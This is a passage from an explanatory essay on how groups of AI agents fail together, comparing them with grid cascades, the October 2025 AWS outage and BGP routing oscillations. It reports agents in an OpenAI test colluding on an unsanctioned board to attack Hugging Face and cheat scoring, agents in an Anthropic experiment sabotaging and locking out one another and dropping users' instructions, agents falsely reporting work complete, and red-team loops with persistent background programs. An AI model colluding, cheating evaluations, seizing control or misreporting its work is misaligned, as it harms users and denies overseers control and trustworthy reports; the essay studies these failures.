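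Language models could deepen such a fall. Wang and Saxena simulated a market crash the size of the one in 2010 and added 400 language-model agents that sell when prices drop. The price fell by 17.3% instead of 9.2%, although nobody had attacked the agents or fed them false news. The result depends on how many agents react this way and how closely the simulation matches a real exchange.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

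The Amazon Web Services outage on the night of 19 October 2025 began with several automated processes maintaining one record. Amazon describes the sequence in detail in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

Many websites and many of Amazon's other services depend on its database DynamoDB. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One automated process, the planner, regularly issued new lists of the database's addresses, and three independent processes called enactors put the lists into use. Amazon ran three so that updates would continue if one failed.

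That night, one enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use. By the time it finished, another enactor had installed a much newer list, and the slow enactor overwrote that list with its own older one. The faster enactor then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes lists that are many versions out of date, and so deleted the list now in use. The database no longer had any address, and the damaged records prevented all three enactors from restoring one.

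Checking the age of a list and deleting old lists are both good precautions. They were dangerous together because the check relied on old information, just as the hospital robots relied on an outdated traffic map.

Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the outage continued. Amazon's service for renting out virtual machines keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and must renew it regularly. Many leases had lapsed while the database was unreachable. The program in charge tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the renewals timed out before they finished and rejoined the queue. The overload sustained itself after the original fault was gone, as in Charapko's example. Staff had no established procedure for this, but they eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program. The leases were restored about three hours after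 the addresses.

New machines then started before receiving their network settings and failed their health checks. Another automated system therefore took them out of service, then put them back when they passed a later check. This switching put so much load on the health-check system that it slowed down too, and engineers turned off part of the automation. Services returned to normal more than 14 hours after the first fault.

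The account comes from the company responsible, and no outside investigator has published a comparable one. Still, the company is unusually specific about its own mistakes. None of the processes it describes used or needed a language model.

### A message loop that lasted nine days

Language-model agents can keep one another busy in a similar way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could message people and some of the other agents on Discord. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks and tried to make them fail.

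This was a red-team study, in which people deliberately search for weaknesses. Its purpose was to show that certain failures can happen, and it does not estimate how often they would occur in normal use.

A false alarm got the researchers interested in loops. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried four ways of creating a real loop.

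An agent named Ash was asked to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. In the next attempt, Ash had to record each check in the file it was watching. It handed the job to two background programs that would run forever and reported that the set-up was complete. In the third attempt, a conversation between Ash and an agent named Flux went wrong when Flux mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's. Flux recovered after about six minutes.

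In the fourth attempt, which succeeded, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Without being asked, they also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux started a background program to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

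The exchange used few resources, only about a third more than a single coding agent in Agyemang and colleagues' test used before stopping partway through its task. The instruction to end every message with a question also made a long exchange likely, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would have one without it.

The number of messages per round did not grow because each message drew exactly one reply. If each agent answered only nine in ten messages, an exchange would last ten messages on average. If three agents shared a channel and each answered every message from the others, one message would draw two replies, those would draw four, and the tenth round would contain 1,024. Whether an exchange dies out, persists or grows depends on the average number of replies per message, just as Watts's cascades depend on the number of further links.

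These agents can decide to stop and still fail to do so. In another of the case studies, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but then responded to the next person who addressed it. It could not mute the channel. Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed there.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents came together without anyone arranging it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

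*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they found the message board while looking for ways to cheat. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the test was scored.

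In their first hours on the board, the agents had little structure beyond an open channel, but they soon agreed on ways to name themselves, mark questions and answers, and divide up the work. Some work had an "owner", and agents could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering with it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent became a central organiser. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to it.

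The attack therefore resulted mainly from coordination that OpenAI did not want, so it is a poor example of agents failing for lack of structure. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes it as collusion in a setting meant to keep the agents independent.

The agents' interactions showed signs of instability before and during the attack. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down the internal service they were using to communicate, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During the attack, one group's traffic blocked another group's queue, and the first group ignored requests to pause. One agent invited vetoes of a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for them, and went ahead when none arrived.

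The structure was also vulnerable to the loss of its organisers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, although the lack of useful results also contributed.

### How much spread from agent to agent

On 11 July, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents active on the board after one agent reported a breakthrough. This looks like a threshold cascade. In their written reasoning, some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised the attack was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

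But the same rise could occur with little influence between agents. Hundreds of them shared a model and a goal and read the same news at about the same time. Each might have joined on learning that a promising method existed, even if no other agent had used it. Wang and Saxena's traders all sold after one headline without watching one another. The agents on the board also shared a false belief that didn't need to spread between them. They concluded from the published description of the test that the scoring would examine how they had obtained their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the scoring did not examine this, and much of the agents' effort was pointless.

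Selection is another difficulty. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. The 90% applies only to agents on the board, and tens of thousands of others never appeared there. OpenAI's training may also have contributed, because it had taught models to work with other agents on some tasks, a habit they may have carried over to strangers.

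Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its output and expect that others remain.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same information about what is possible and varying how many peers appear to have acted on it. If the number of peers makes no difference, the agents are responding to the information itself. If more agents join as the number rises, the results would show roughly where their thresholds lie. The incident does not allow this comparison. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of misaligned behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit, but he suspects that the messages most likely to spread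 in a real group are difficult to simulate.

### Where the comparison with grids and networks fails

The comparison holds best where agents use ordinary infrastructure. A server that receives too many requests fails in the same way whether a simple script or a language model sent them, and the outage of 4 July can be explained without a theory of what the agents were thinking. Retries, spare capacity and the route load takes matter as much for agents as for any other users.

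Watts's finding that having many neighbours protects against cascades holds less well for decisions. On the message board, every agent could in principle see every other, so the first one to attack was less than 0.1% of the group. In Watts's model, a single attacker would not have set off the others in such a dense network. Yet hundreds followed within hours, which suggests that agents respond more to a message's content and apparent sender than to the share of their neighbours that have acted. If so, a single persuasive message can travel further in a dense network, as a disease does, and having many neighbours no longer offers protection.

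Agents can also refuse to take part, unlike a power line, which has to carry its share of the current. Some agents that came across the board did refuse. Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group, but OpenAI's account, published the same day, mentions agents that took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. Others corrected mistakes. When one agent confidently made a wrong forecast of when the agents' machines would restart, others soon disproved it.

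Agents can repair the kind of clash that emptied Amazon's address record. Wijk and colleagues describe a case in which only one agent was supposed to write to a shared file, but it fell silent after the file disappeared. A second agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it noticed the change, thanked the other and stopped writing. Amazon's slow enactor could not detect that the situation had changed. This is only one anecdote, though, and elsewhere on the board agents overwrote each other's work despite a posted hold.

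The same flexibility makes agents harder to contain than a failure in a power grid, where a line that an operator disconnects stays out until somebody reconnects it. In early July, OpenAI's staff replaced the overloaded service, which erased an earlier message board. The staff handling the outage had not recognised the board's importance. Within days, agents in new test runs had built another one, because they again had impossible tasks and a shared service.

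## Incompatible goals with no one to settle them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had the same goal. Agents with incompatible goals can interfere with one another indefinitely, even if they all have current information and enough resources.

Suppose two nurses share an office thermostat. One wants 19 degrees and the other wants 23, and each resets the dial when they come in. At least one nurse always has a reason to change the setting, so it has no resting point. The hospital robots did have a resting point and would have reached it if they had reacted less strongly, whereas nurses who react more slowly would only change the dial less often.

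### Three networks that never settle

Internet routing is a precise example of this problem. The Internet consists of thousands of separately managed networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach and by what route. Each operator ranks the available routes as it likes, based on cost, contracts or performance, with little or no global coordination.

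In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) studied when such rankings let the networks settle. They call a set of routes stable if every network has its own highest-ranked route among those its neighbours' current choices make possible. Some rankings allow no stable set of routes.

*Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) describes a small case, which it credits to Griffin and colleagues and to earlier work by Varadhan and colleagues. Networks 1, 2 and 3 form a ring around a destination, and each has a direct link to it. Network 1 prefers to send its traffic through network 3, network 3 through network 2, and network 2 through network 1. Each network's second choice is its direct link, and the networks use no other routes. Network 1 can therefore use its preferred route only while network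 3 uses its own direct link.

Suppose that network 2 starts with its favourite route and the other two use their direct links.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | through 1 | direct | Network 1 switches to the route through 3. This breaks network 2's route, so 2 returns to its direct link. |
| through 3 | direct | direct | Network 3 switches to the route through 2. This breaks network 1's route, so 1 returns to its direct link. |
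| direct | direct | through 2 | Network 2 switches to the route through 1. This breaks network 3's route, so 3 returns to its direct link. |

After six changes, the networks are back where they started, and the cycle repeats.

In each of the eight possible arrangements, at least one network has a reason to change its route. The table covers three of them. In three others, two networks try to go through a neighbour and one goes direct. One of those two has no working route, because the neighbour it relies on isn't using its own direct link, so it has to change. In the seventh, all three go direct, and each can get a better route by switching. In the eighth, none goes direct, so no traffic arrives and all three have to change.

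Each network should go direct exactly when its clockwise neighbour doesn't, so for the group to settle, direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring. This is impossible with three networks. With four, the routes can alternate, and the group can settle in either of two ways. Adding or removing a single network can therefore determine whether the group can settle, even if every operator keeps the same kind of preference.

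When two networks each prefer to route traffic through the other, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one network uses its preferred route and the other goes direct. The rankings don't determine which network goes direct. If both keep switching at the same moment, they can alternate forever between two direct routes and two broken ones.

Operators would find such trouble hard to predict. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of rankings has a stable outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. They also gave an example in which the failure of one link turned a system with a stable outcome into one with none.

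A "dispute wheel" is a circle of networks in which each prefers a route through the next one to a route of its own, as in the ring of three. If the networks' rankings of routes contain no dispute wheel, the networks have exactly one stable outcome, always reach it, and still settle after any links fail. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since some systems with a dispute wheel also settle.

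It is uncertain how much harm these conflicts have done on the real Internet. In an earlier paper, *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, Griffin and colleagues wrote that this kind of endless oscillation did not seem to have happened yet. In 2002, they said nobody knew whether conflicting rankings had caused any of the observed instability.

### Rules about customers and providers

Operators could prevent these conflicts by publishing their rankings in a central registry, where a program would check them. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, identified three obstacles. Many operators might not want to reveal their rankings, the check is NP-complete, and a system that passed it could still fail after a link broke or an operator changed its policy.

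They looked instead at the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the Internet. Two peers carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Gao and Rexford proved that the following conditions guarantee stability:

- A network may announce all its routes to its customers, but it announces to peers and providers only its own destinations and routes it learned from customers.
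- It ranks every route through a customer above every route through a peer or provider.
- No network is an indirect provider of itself. If A provides for B and B provides for C, then C doesn't provide for A.

Under these conditions, the networks settle from any starting point and in whatever order they update their routes. They also settle again after links or whole networks fail.

The proof works through the hierarchy in two passes, in an order that keeps any network's choice from depending on itself through a circle of others. The first pass goes upward from the destination, from customers to providers. A network that can use a route through a customer always does, so its choice depends only on its customers, whose choices have already settled. The second pass goes downward and covers the networks with no customer route. They choose among routes from providers, whose choices have settled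 by then, and from peers, which announce only the customer routes that settled in the first pass.

These conditions exclude the ring of three. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three networks, so every direct route is a customer route. A network may then prefer its neighbour's route only if the neighbour is also its customer. For all three to prefer their neighbours' routes, network 3 would have to pay network 1, network 1 pay network 2, and network 2 pay network 3, making each an indirect provider of itself. Without that circle of payments, at least one network must prefer its direct link. If network 3 does, it keeps its direct link, network 1 routes through network 3, network 2 uses its direct link, and no network has a reason to change.

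Operators also have a financial reason to obey the ranking rule, because they don't have to pay their customers to carry traffic. Gao and Rexford suggest this might explain why routes on the Internet had not oscillated endlessly. Their rules are a coordinating structure even though nobody administers them, because they determine in advance which preference takes priority.

Operators can follow the first two rules without consulting anyone, but Feamster and colleagues point out that the third concerns the whole system. The ranking rule can also be inconvenient. In 2001, the network PSINet stopped exchanging traffic directly with AboveNet, cutting AboveNet off from PSINet's customers. AboveNet became a customer of a third network, Verio, to reach them. Under the rule, Verio would then have had to rank AboveNet's routes above any others to the same destinations, whether or not this suited Verio.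 Backup links require cooperation, because an operator can't tell that a route uses a distant backup link unless other networks label it.

Feamster and colleagues then asked what would guarantee stability if operators set their rankings independently and could hide any route from any neighbour. They proved that operators would essentially have to rank routes by length, shortest first. This rule is easy to check, but it removes most of the freedom that made independent rankings attractive.

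### Three agents and one server

Software agents that share a server usually have no comparable hierarchy. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of one model had to rewrite the same backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server. The backend was written in Python, and each copy had instructions to move it to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. Similar behaviour in real use had inspired the test.

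Whatever language the backend was in, at least two of the three agents had not followed their instructions. These agents had to change the same program, whereas some models in Anthropic's separate test of agents building a game avoided clashes by keeping to their own files.

Whether such a group can reach a stable state depends on what the agents count as success. If an agent cares only about having the backend in its own language, a working backend in another language is no better than a broken one, so it loses nothing by overwriting the others' work. But a person who asks for a new language presumably also wants the service to keep running. An agent that gives this enough weight may do better by stopping than by continuing to overwrite the others' work. In a related point about literal instructions, Anthropic notes that someone who asks an agent to buy shoes also cares about their size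 and price.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work, locking one another out of the shared machine, running programs that repeatedly shut down the others' software, and disguising their own software so it wouldn't be shut down too. This is positive feedback, because each agent's defense of its work looks to the others like a new attack.

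Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. An episode ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. The fourth group was episodes that remained unsettled after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. According to a commentary on the experiment by the company Hyrax, force ended 61% of the Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of the Opus 4.6 episodes. If so, at most about 40% of either model's episodes ended in a truce. With 120 episodes per model, the gap between these models and Mythos 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours, in some cases because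 agents gave up and refused to escalate.

#### Force first, then peace

The high rate of truces makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, an agent first won by forcibly locking others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that these models "often" locked others out before resolving the conflict productively, and that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force more quickly. Hyrax goes further, saying that these models typically attacked first.

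The classification records only how an episode ended, so a truce after a lockout counts the same as a truce reached without any hostile action. On a live service, users could have lost access or data before the truce. To judge how safe a model is in such a conflict, one would also want to know how many episodes included a lockout and how long each lockout lasted.

One Mythos Preview agent wrote in its reasoning that a lockout could harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the service unusable. It could have avoided choosing between them by stopping to ask a person. Many of the agents that made peace eventually recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

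#### Truces that drop the users' instructions

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The losers handed the backend to the winner. The agent that wanted Rust, a language known for speed, had proposed an objective test partly because it expected Rust to win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and was careful not to let the others suspect it of choosing a convenient measure.

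This ended the fight, but the losing agents gave up their own users' instructions. Two of the three instructions had to fail in any case, since the backend could end up in only one language, and the contest at least rested on evidence and left a working program. But the agents chose to decide it by speed, ignoring other reasons a user might have had for choosing a language, such as that the staff knew it or that other software depended on it.

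Anthropic counts a truce whether the agents ask a person to decide or settle the conflict through a contest among themselves. Only the first leaves that choice with the people responsible. The 98% figure therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting, and is weak evidence of how often they did what their users would have wanted.

Routing can also settle into a state that the operators did not intend. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2004) describes configurations with several stable states, where this can happen. The unintended state is as stable as the intended one, so the system doesn't correct itself. An operator who checked only whether the routes had stopped changing would miss the problem.

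#### How far the results reach

All the models came from one developer, and the three agents in each episode were copies of the same model. Copies may more easily predict one another's reasoning and agree on a fair test. Agents from different developers might take longer to resolve their conflict, or never do so.

Anthropic also designed the conflict by giving the agents incompatible instructions and enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. The experiment shows what agents may do in that situation but not how often it arises. Anthropic published the results on its own website without peer review. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to cooperate, which is unclear. If it had, the difference between the models may reflect that training more than their general capability.

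### Negotiation with a mediator

The agents in the migration experiment had to discover the conflict before they could discuss it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents that negotiated from the start, and varied whether anyone helped them.

Three agents had to plan a cultural festival together. The first represented an East Asian community and wanted a large performance at midday. The second represented a South Asian religious community and required complete silence at midday and bare feet in sacred areas. The third represented a modern Western community and insisted on shoes for safety. They also disagreed about food and photography. Huang and colleagues gave the agents these exaggerated positions to make agreement difficult, so the experiment is not evidence of how real communities negotiate.

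In each of ten rounds, the three agents stated their positions at the same time. A fourth agent then summarised them, listed the remaining conflicts and scored the progress towards agreement from 0 to 10. Huang and colleagues counted a negotiation as a failure if the score never reached 8. In three negotiations, the fourth agent only summarised and scored, while in three others it also proposed compromises, such as moving the performance to leave part of midday silent, or laying a special floor that would be safe without shoes.

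Without proposals, two of the three negotiations failed, and their scores stayed near 5. The third negotiation's score rose above 8 only occasionally, between rounds 7 and 10. In one of the failures, the first agent gradually moved its performance from noon to eleven o'clock, but the second regarded midday silence as a spiritual necessity, and they still didn't reach an agreement. With proposals, scores in all three negotiations rose sharply by the second or third round, then passed 8 and were mostly between 9 and 10.

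The sample is very small, at six negotiations. If two were bound to fail and proposals made no difference, both failures would still be in the group without proposals one time in five. The scores separate the groups more clearly than the count of failures does, but they may be too high for the group with proposals, because the agent that proposed the compromises also judged how close the others were to accepting them. A separate judge that didn't know which negotiations had included proposals would give a fairer comparison.

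Huang and colleagues describe the failures as "non-convergence without an arbitrator", but their fourth agent was a mediator with no power to impose a decision. Its proposals could work because the festival left room for compromise. A performance can take place at another hour, and a safe floor can serve the purpose of shoes. No mediator can give all three networks in the ring their favourite routes, or make one backend satisfy three users who each insist on a different language. In those cases, the group can settle only if someone gives way, and without a rule or an arbiter to decide who, the agent most willing to use force may decide.

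## Joint work whose parts depend on each other

Agents that share a goal and don't fight can still produce something that doesn't work. Two agents may write the same function, one edit may undo another, or the group may settle on an answer before anyone mentions the fact that rules it out. How often this happens depends largely on how much the parts of the work rely on each other.

### Searches that divide cleanly

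Searching for security flaws in software is close to ideal work for a group, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's findings. Anthropic gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and identical instructions to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search alone, each in an assigned section of code.

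With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group also ran for much longer, using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw, while the independent agents used 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories, and Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only inside them. If we count only the flaws in core code but all of the group's tokens, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this code. Because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

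The group's advantage therefore came mostly from choosing where to look. Its agents moved to code where flaws seemed easiest to find, built themselves tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both searches, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

### A game built by up to 80 agents

The parts of a computer game are much harder to separate. If one agent changes how the game stores a player's belongings, it can break the shop another agent built. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each group had a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours.

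The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to change the main copy of the code. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents had merged into the main copy by the end. It also measured code sharing, which for one agent and one file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent that wrote 30 of a file's 100 lines scores 0.7 for that file. The agent's overall score is an average across its files, with more weight on files where it wrote a larger share. An agent that works only in files nobody else touches scores zero, and one that mostly makes small contributions to other agents' files scores close to one.

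Agents using the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents opened 980, and both closed few of them. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The fraction merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

A simple model shows why size alone can do this. Suppose each agent has one change open, and any two changes have a 2% chance of clashing. In a group of 10, the chance that a given change clashes with none of the other nine is 0.98⁹, or 83%. In a group of 80, it is 0.98⁷⁹, or 20%. The agents in the larger group are just as competent, but each change can clash with 79 others instead of nine.

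Agents can lower the 2% by avoiding one another's files. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this, merging most of their changes while sharing hardly any code. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high fraction of its changes while sharing relatively more code, and even its sharing was low in absolute terms.

Neither measure shows whether the parts fit together. Merge software flags edits that touch the same lines, but it would not detect a mismatch such as a shop that charges gold in a game where monsters drop only silver. All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, their interfaces were inscrutable, and they were very hard to learn.

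Anthropic also compared three prompts. The basic one told agents to form teams and work together, the second prescribed types of team, such as core programming and play testing, and the third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, but this is weak evidence against assigned roles in general. Anthropic says the models have poor taste in games, and better organisation may not lead to a better game if no agent can design a good one.

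A job title in a prompt may also give an agent little real authority. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a technology company that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents. He told one to act as chief executive, but the software gave it no control over the others and did not set them up to follow its lead.

### Pairs of programmers

A game has no answer key, so it is hard to tell which clashes ruined it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 programming tasks with answer keys. Each task gives each of two agents a different feature to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features to prove that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks the model solutions for the individual features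 conflicted. A pair succeeded if its changes merged and the resulting program passed the tests for both features.

In the January 2026 version, pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. In the later conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed as a pair about half the time, even when each agent could implement its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Dividing the work therefore doesn't have to cause this many failures, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

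Agents that could message each other spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. For most models this substantially reduced merge conflicts, but success rates did not differ significantly from those of pairs that couldn't communicate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents can agree on where to edit without agreeing on what to build. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, so the program failed even though their edits merged.

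When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Agents in conflict-free runs also referred to specific line numbers more often. These are correlations, so the same agents might have avoided conflict anyway, but early plans were associated with fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand:

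- In 42%, one agent clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported it complete, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

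Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner was about to cause a merge conflict by adding a shared block of code. The partner replied that it would add the complete block, including the first agent's part.

Such failures were harder to catch because the agents worked in separate copies and couldn't see each other's code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose work they can't see. They recommend that agents exchange details their partner can check, such as the exact name and inputs of a function.

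On 46 apparently easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if every added agent brings another part that has to work. If each agent independently had an 83% chance of getting its part right, which would produce the two-agent result, four agents would succeed 47% of the time. If instead each pair of agents had a 68.6% chance of producing compatible work, four agents would succeed only 10% of the time, because they form six pairs. The observed 30% lies between these two figures, as one would expect if individual mistakes and clashes between pairs both contribute.

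### Twenty equals and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had similar problems on a much larger project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company first gave its agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

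A lock can cause this even if every agent follows the rules. If each of the twenty agents needs the lock for a third of its working cycle, three agents are enough to keep it constantly in use, so the group can never produce more than three agents' worth of work and the other seventeen only add to the waiting time.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if another agent had altered the file since the first one read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the whole project, and they worked for long periods without progress. Small changes reduce the risk of a clash, as private files did in Anthropic's game, but they leave the work of connecting the parts undone.

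In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that when Cursor required every change to leave the program completely correct, a single typo could halt the whole system. Many agents then rushed to fix the same problem and overwrote one another's work. Cursor found it better to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors and correct them before release.

Cursor eventually replaced the equal agents with planners that divided up the work and workers that carried it out without talking to one another. Hundreds of agents could then work on one project. Cursor built this division into the software that ran the agents, whereas Anthropic only described roles in a prompt, which may explain why Cursor's result seems to contradict Anthropic's finding about roles. Cursor also changed its models and instructions along the way, so its account is not a controlled comparison.

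### When one agent does better than a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, made a more controlled comparison. They used six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same while varying the model and the way agents worked together. This produced 260 configurations. The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives the details of the five arrangements:

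- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work apart, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralized agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the task, and checks and combines the results.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also exchange some messages directly.

The table shows the preprint's figures for two of the team arrangements. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

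| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% |

Across all benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and losses. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, a video game, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although both were immediately available, and only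 the third agent did necessary work.

This waste did more harm because the computing budget was fixed. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns and a centralized team took 27.7, so the team had less computing for each turn. The results therefore show how best to spend a given budget, but a team with a larger budget might still do better.

Agents that divide a task also divide their knowledge of it. A single agent keeps the whole history of its work in one place, while members of a team have to compress theirs into messages. In the preprint, agents in independent teams overlooked something already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams, where the orchestrator brought the findings together. Too much communication also caused failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which had a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralized ones.

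#### How much do teams amplify errors?

The preprint also gives each arrangement an error amplification factor, which estimates from records of the agents' work how much extra computation errors caused, rather than how many answers were wrong. With a single agent at 1, the factor is 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralized and 17.2 for independent teams. The share of tasks failed rose much less, from 53.4% for single agents to 63.0% for independent teams, a factor of about 1.2.

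The ranking fits the idea that a checker catches mistakes before they reach the final answer. Independent agents have no checker, but they also can't pass errors to one another, so their high amplification factor doesn't indicate a cascade. Amplification by itself did not significantly predict success once the statistical model controlled for the other measurements. The published version keeps the narrower finding that the effect of amplification depends on how well a single agent does (p = 0.030). In the preprint's model, amplification is more harmful when the single agent already performs well. But each arrangement has only one amplification factor, which the researchers applied to every benchmark, so the data can't easily separate its effect from other differences between arrangements.

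#### The point at which a team stops helping

According to the published study, the best predictor of whether a team helps is how well one agent does alone. Exchanging messages adds overhead even when a team has little to gain. If one agent already solves 90% of the tasks, even a perfect team can add only ten percentage points.

The preprint puts the threshold at a success rate of about 45%. In its statistical model, leaving smaller terms aside, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

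0.040 − 0.236·b

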